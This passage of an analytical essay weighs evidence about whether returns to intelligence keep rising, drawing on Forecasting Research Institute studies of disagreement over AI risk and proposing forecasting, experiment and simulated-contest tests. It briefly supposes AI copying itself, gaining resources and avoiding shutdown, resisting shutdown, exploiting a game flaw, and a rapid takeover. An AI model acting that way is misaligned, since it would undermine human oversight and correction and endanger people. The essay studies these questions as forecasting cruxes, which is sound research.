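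### What disputants say would change their minds

Most people in the dispute don't start at even odds. Suppose one person gives R a 10 per cent chance and another gives it 90. If t is 0.3, unlimited successes in one domain multiply everyone's odds by 13/7. This moves the sceptic to 17 per cent and the believer to 94, narrowing the gap between them from 80 points to 77.

A real attempt to settle such a dispute had a similar result. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an almost equally severe and lasting collapse. The median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent among the worried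 participants and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked these by value of information, a measure of how much someone expects an answer to change their belief. It accounts for how likely each answer is, so a question about a shocking event scores low if hardly anyone expects the event. Someone who puts the chance of the catastrophe at 20 per cent, and would move to 28 per cent if the answer were yes and 15.7 per cent if it were no, has found a relatively good question. Even so, its value is only about 2 per cent of the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens.

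Two of the questions concerned mathematics and forecasting. A third was whether an organisation such as METR would find that AI can make workable plans to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The figures are group medians:

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Chance of yes: worried / sceptics | Worried group's risk estimate: if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate: if yes / if no |
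|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of several famous problems in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.75% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% / 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
| AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |

AI has since solved famous problems of the kind named in the mathematics question, which the sceptics had thought twice as likely as the worried group did. Neither group expected it to matter much. The forecasting question is similar to the contest that Metaculus runs each season, in which AI and professional forecasters now perform about equally well.

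The question about copying and shutdown was one of the best cruxes. A yes would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten, but the sceptics gave a yes only a 1 per cent chance. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that settling the question would reduce the expected gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 per cent.

These are estimates of catastrophe, which depends on an AI's goals and on how people respond as well as on its power, so someone could expect enormous returns to intelligence and still think that AI will be safe. The groups' forecasts of AI's ability and power are more relevant to the returns to intelligence. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100; the sceptics gave this a 90 per cent chance and the worried group 88. Rosenberg and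 colleagues also asked when AI would have as much power relative to humans as humans had relative to other species in 2023. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Different expectations about regulation and AI's goals may explain part of this gap, but different views of the returns to intelligence probably explain part of it too. Rosenberg and colleagues list the long delay the sceptics expect between capable AI and dominant AI as a subject for further research.

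The estimates are unstable. Participants spent at most ten minutes on most questions. When the worried group spent an hour on a question about two deadly AI accidents, the second worse than the first, their median estimate of the risk after such accidents fell from 37 to 17 per cent. Several people also lowered their estimates during the project because governments had begun to take AI seriously, although the group had not expected particular policies to change their estimates much.

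For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group would have learned a good deal if AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, had changed their minds, but the median sceptic would have learned nothing.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), an overlapping project by the same institute, used 24 expert interviews to develop 75 questions that might be informative, then asked eight superforecasters to judge a selection. Those due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Concerned experts and superforecasters disagreed about which questions were useful. The experts ranked the question of whether machines would match human intelligence by 2050 third of 13, while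 the superforecasters ranked it twelfth. With so few people, the exact order means little, but superforecasters in both projects gave more weight to concrete harm than to tests of ability.

That preference makes sense in terms of t. One of the events that McCaslin and colleagues asked about is an AI freezing the bank accounts of 1 per cent of a country. An AI that did this would already have used power in the open world, so little doubt about transfer would remain. However, we would get such evidence only when the harm occurred.

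Ordinary news does change people's minds, but usually not by much. In 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, and 74 per cent of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. Both rounds came before the Navier–Stokes proof. Scientists who have worked on joint studies with their opponents also report modest changes. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said nobody's had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

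Past accuracy also doesn't settle whether to believe superforecasters or subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 predictions that the two groups made in 2022 and found the groups about equally accurate.

### Observations worth waiting for

An observation is useful if the two hypotheses give it very different probabilities and the tested domain is likely to transfer. Let a be the probability of seeing it if the tested domain's own curve keeps rising, and b the probability if that curve has a ceiling near the human level. For someone at even odds, the average change in belief, counting both possible outcomes, is

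$$\frac{t\,(a-b)}{2}.$$

The figures for a, b and t below are guesses, and a reader who disagrees can put in others.

| Observation by the end of 2028 | a | b | t | Belief in R if it happens | If it doesn't | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leads superforecasters by six points on ForecastBench | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 61% | 43% | 9 |
| AI beats the best human teams on causal and long-range questions | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 66% | 44% | 9 |
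| AI gets five times as many results per experiment as the best people | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 63% | 44% | 8 |
| With a tenth of the resources, a stronger AI usually beats people who have weaker AI | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 68% | 40% | 12.5 |

A widening lead over superforecasters is the easiest of these to measure. It has the lowest t because a good forecast gives an agent power only if the agent can act on it.

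Skill at predicting the effects of actions is closer to power, since planning depends on it. Nobody can rerun an election, but a randomised trial measures the average effect of an action. AI and human teams could therefore predict the results of trials of school programmes or advertising campaigns before publication. Long-range forecasts usually take too long to score, but AI can be tested on the past. The Hindustan Times reports that forecasting firms already rerun their systems on old questions, using snapshots of old data. A model trained only on texts from before 2010 could forecast 2025 today. Finding people to compare it with would be harder, because they remember what happened.

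To measure results per experiment, AI would compete with human scientists in the same laboratory and on the same budget. If AI got many more results per experiment than the scientists did, new technology would arrive sooner, including technology that confers power.

The contests would extend handicap chess to something more like politics. In a simulated economy, a stronger AI would start with a tenth of the money and territory and play against people who had more of both and a weaker AI to advise them. The players could trade, form alliances, lie and invent products that the designers hadn't listed. The people would know what they were facing and play for real money. Each group would play once, under rules that the AI hadn't practised, and the organisers would vary the AI's ability and its starting resources separately. They could then measure how large a shortage of resources each increase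 in ability makes up for. I set t at only 0.5 because a simulation is still a bounded game, and an AI might win by exploiting a software flaw that has no counterpart in the world.

### What would count against each side

If a success raises someone's belief in R, a failure has to lower it. In practice, people can avoid lowering it by deciding afterwards what counted as a success. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that their participants pictured different events when they read the same question. If told that an AI had resisted shutdown, worried people might imagine a dangerous machine fighting off a government, while sceptics might imagine a technicality.

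Both sides could instead agree now on thresholds for the end of 2028:

| Test | Counts against a ceiling | Counts against continuing returns |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | AI scores 75 or more | AI is less than two points ahead of superforecasters |
| Causal and long-range questions | AI beats the best human teams on both | AI is no better than those teams on either |
| Results per experiment | At least five times the human rate | Less than 1.5 times the human rate |
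| Simulated contests | AI usually wins with a tenth of the resources | AI usually loses with half the resources, and newer models do no better |

Results in between would move belief less. The right-hand column counts only if AI has clearly improved on other hard tasks in the meantime, because a flat score from models that have stopped improving isn't evidence of a ceiling. The thresholds should also specify which systems count. In Wilson's summer results, the ten best bots scored -0.26 against the professionals and a team of all 274 scored -12.08, so someone who chose the team afterwards could report either near-parity or a clear defeat.

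### Thresholds that earlier tests miss

Returns to intelligence might stay flat for a while and then jump. This may have happened with early humans, if a moderate gain in ability let them build up a culture for the first time. Tests on AI systems slightly better than people could therefore suggest a ceiling just before a jump.

Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance of a jump somewhere in the next ten equal steps of ability, and that it is equally likely to come at any step. If we test one step and see no jump, the chance that one still lies ahead is 0.45/0.95, or 47 per cent. After five steps without a jump it is 33 per cent, and after nine it is 9 per cent. So the objection is strong while the tests cover only a small part of the range.

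Many jumps do give some warning, however. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, all of which must succeed. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the plan about once in 200 attempts. With 99 per cent accuracy per step it succeeds 61 per cent of the time, and with 99.9 per cent accuracy it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Someone who recorded only completed plans would see a sudden jump, even though tests of single steps would have shown the failure rate falling from 10 per cent to 1. Contests can hide progress in the same way. An AI that always loses with a tenth of the resources may be losing by less each year, so organisers should record the margin as well as the winner.

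Those measurements won't help if the jump depends on an ability that nobody has thought of testing. A curve that has risen steadily so far could also go flat without warning, so hidden thresholds don't favor either side. They are a reason to keep some probability on both a jump and a plateau beyond the range of the tests.

### Evidence that arrives too late

Observing an agent far above the human range try to gain power in the open world would settle the question, but by then it may be too late to use the knowledge. The small value of the 2030 questions in the institute's 2023 project seems to support this objection, and Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the years before 2030 may contain too little information about 2100.

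Part of the low value comes from arithmetic, though. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of a 1 per cent estimate already contributes 0.1 per cent to the average. Any very confident person would expect to change their estimate little, even if excellent evidence were on its way.

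Small pieces of evidence can also add up. If the answers to ten separate questions each closed 5 per cent of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40 per cent of the original gap. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, since an AI that can copy itself can probably also do several of the other things on the list. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how participants would react to several surprises at once.

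Evidence can also change what people should do without being decisive. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if R is more than 60 per cent likely. Someone who starts at even odds would reject it at first, but should accept it after enough successes in a single domain with t at 0.3, even though those successes can never raise their belief above 65 per cent.

The objection is strongest when AI improves faster than the tests can be completed. A simulated contest might take a few days, a season of forecasting takes months, and a fair comparison of experiments could take a year. If AI takes several years to go from slightly above the best people to far above them, all of these tests can finish in time. If Paul Christiano is right that a takeover could come within six to twelve months, only the quick ones can, and only if somebody has already built the simulation and recruited the players.
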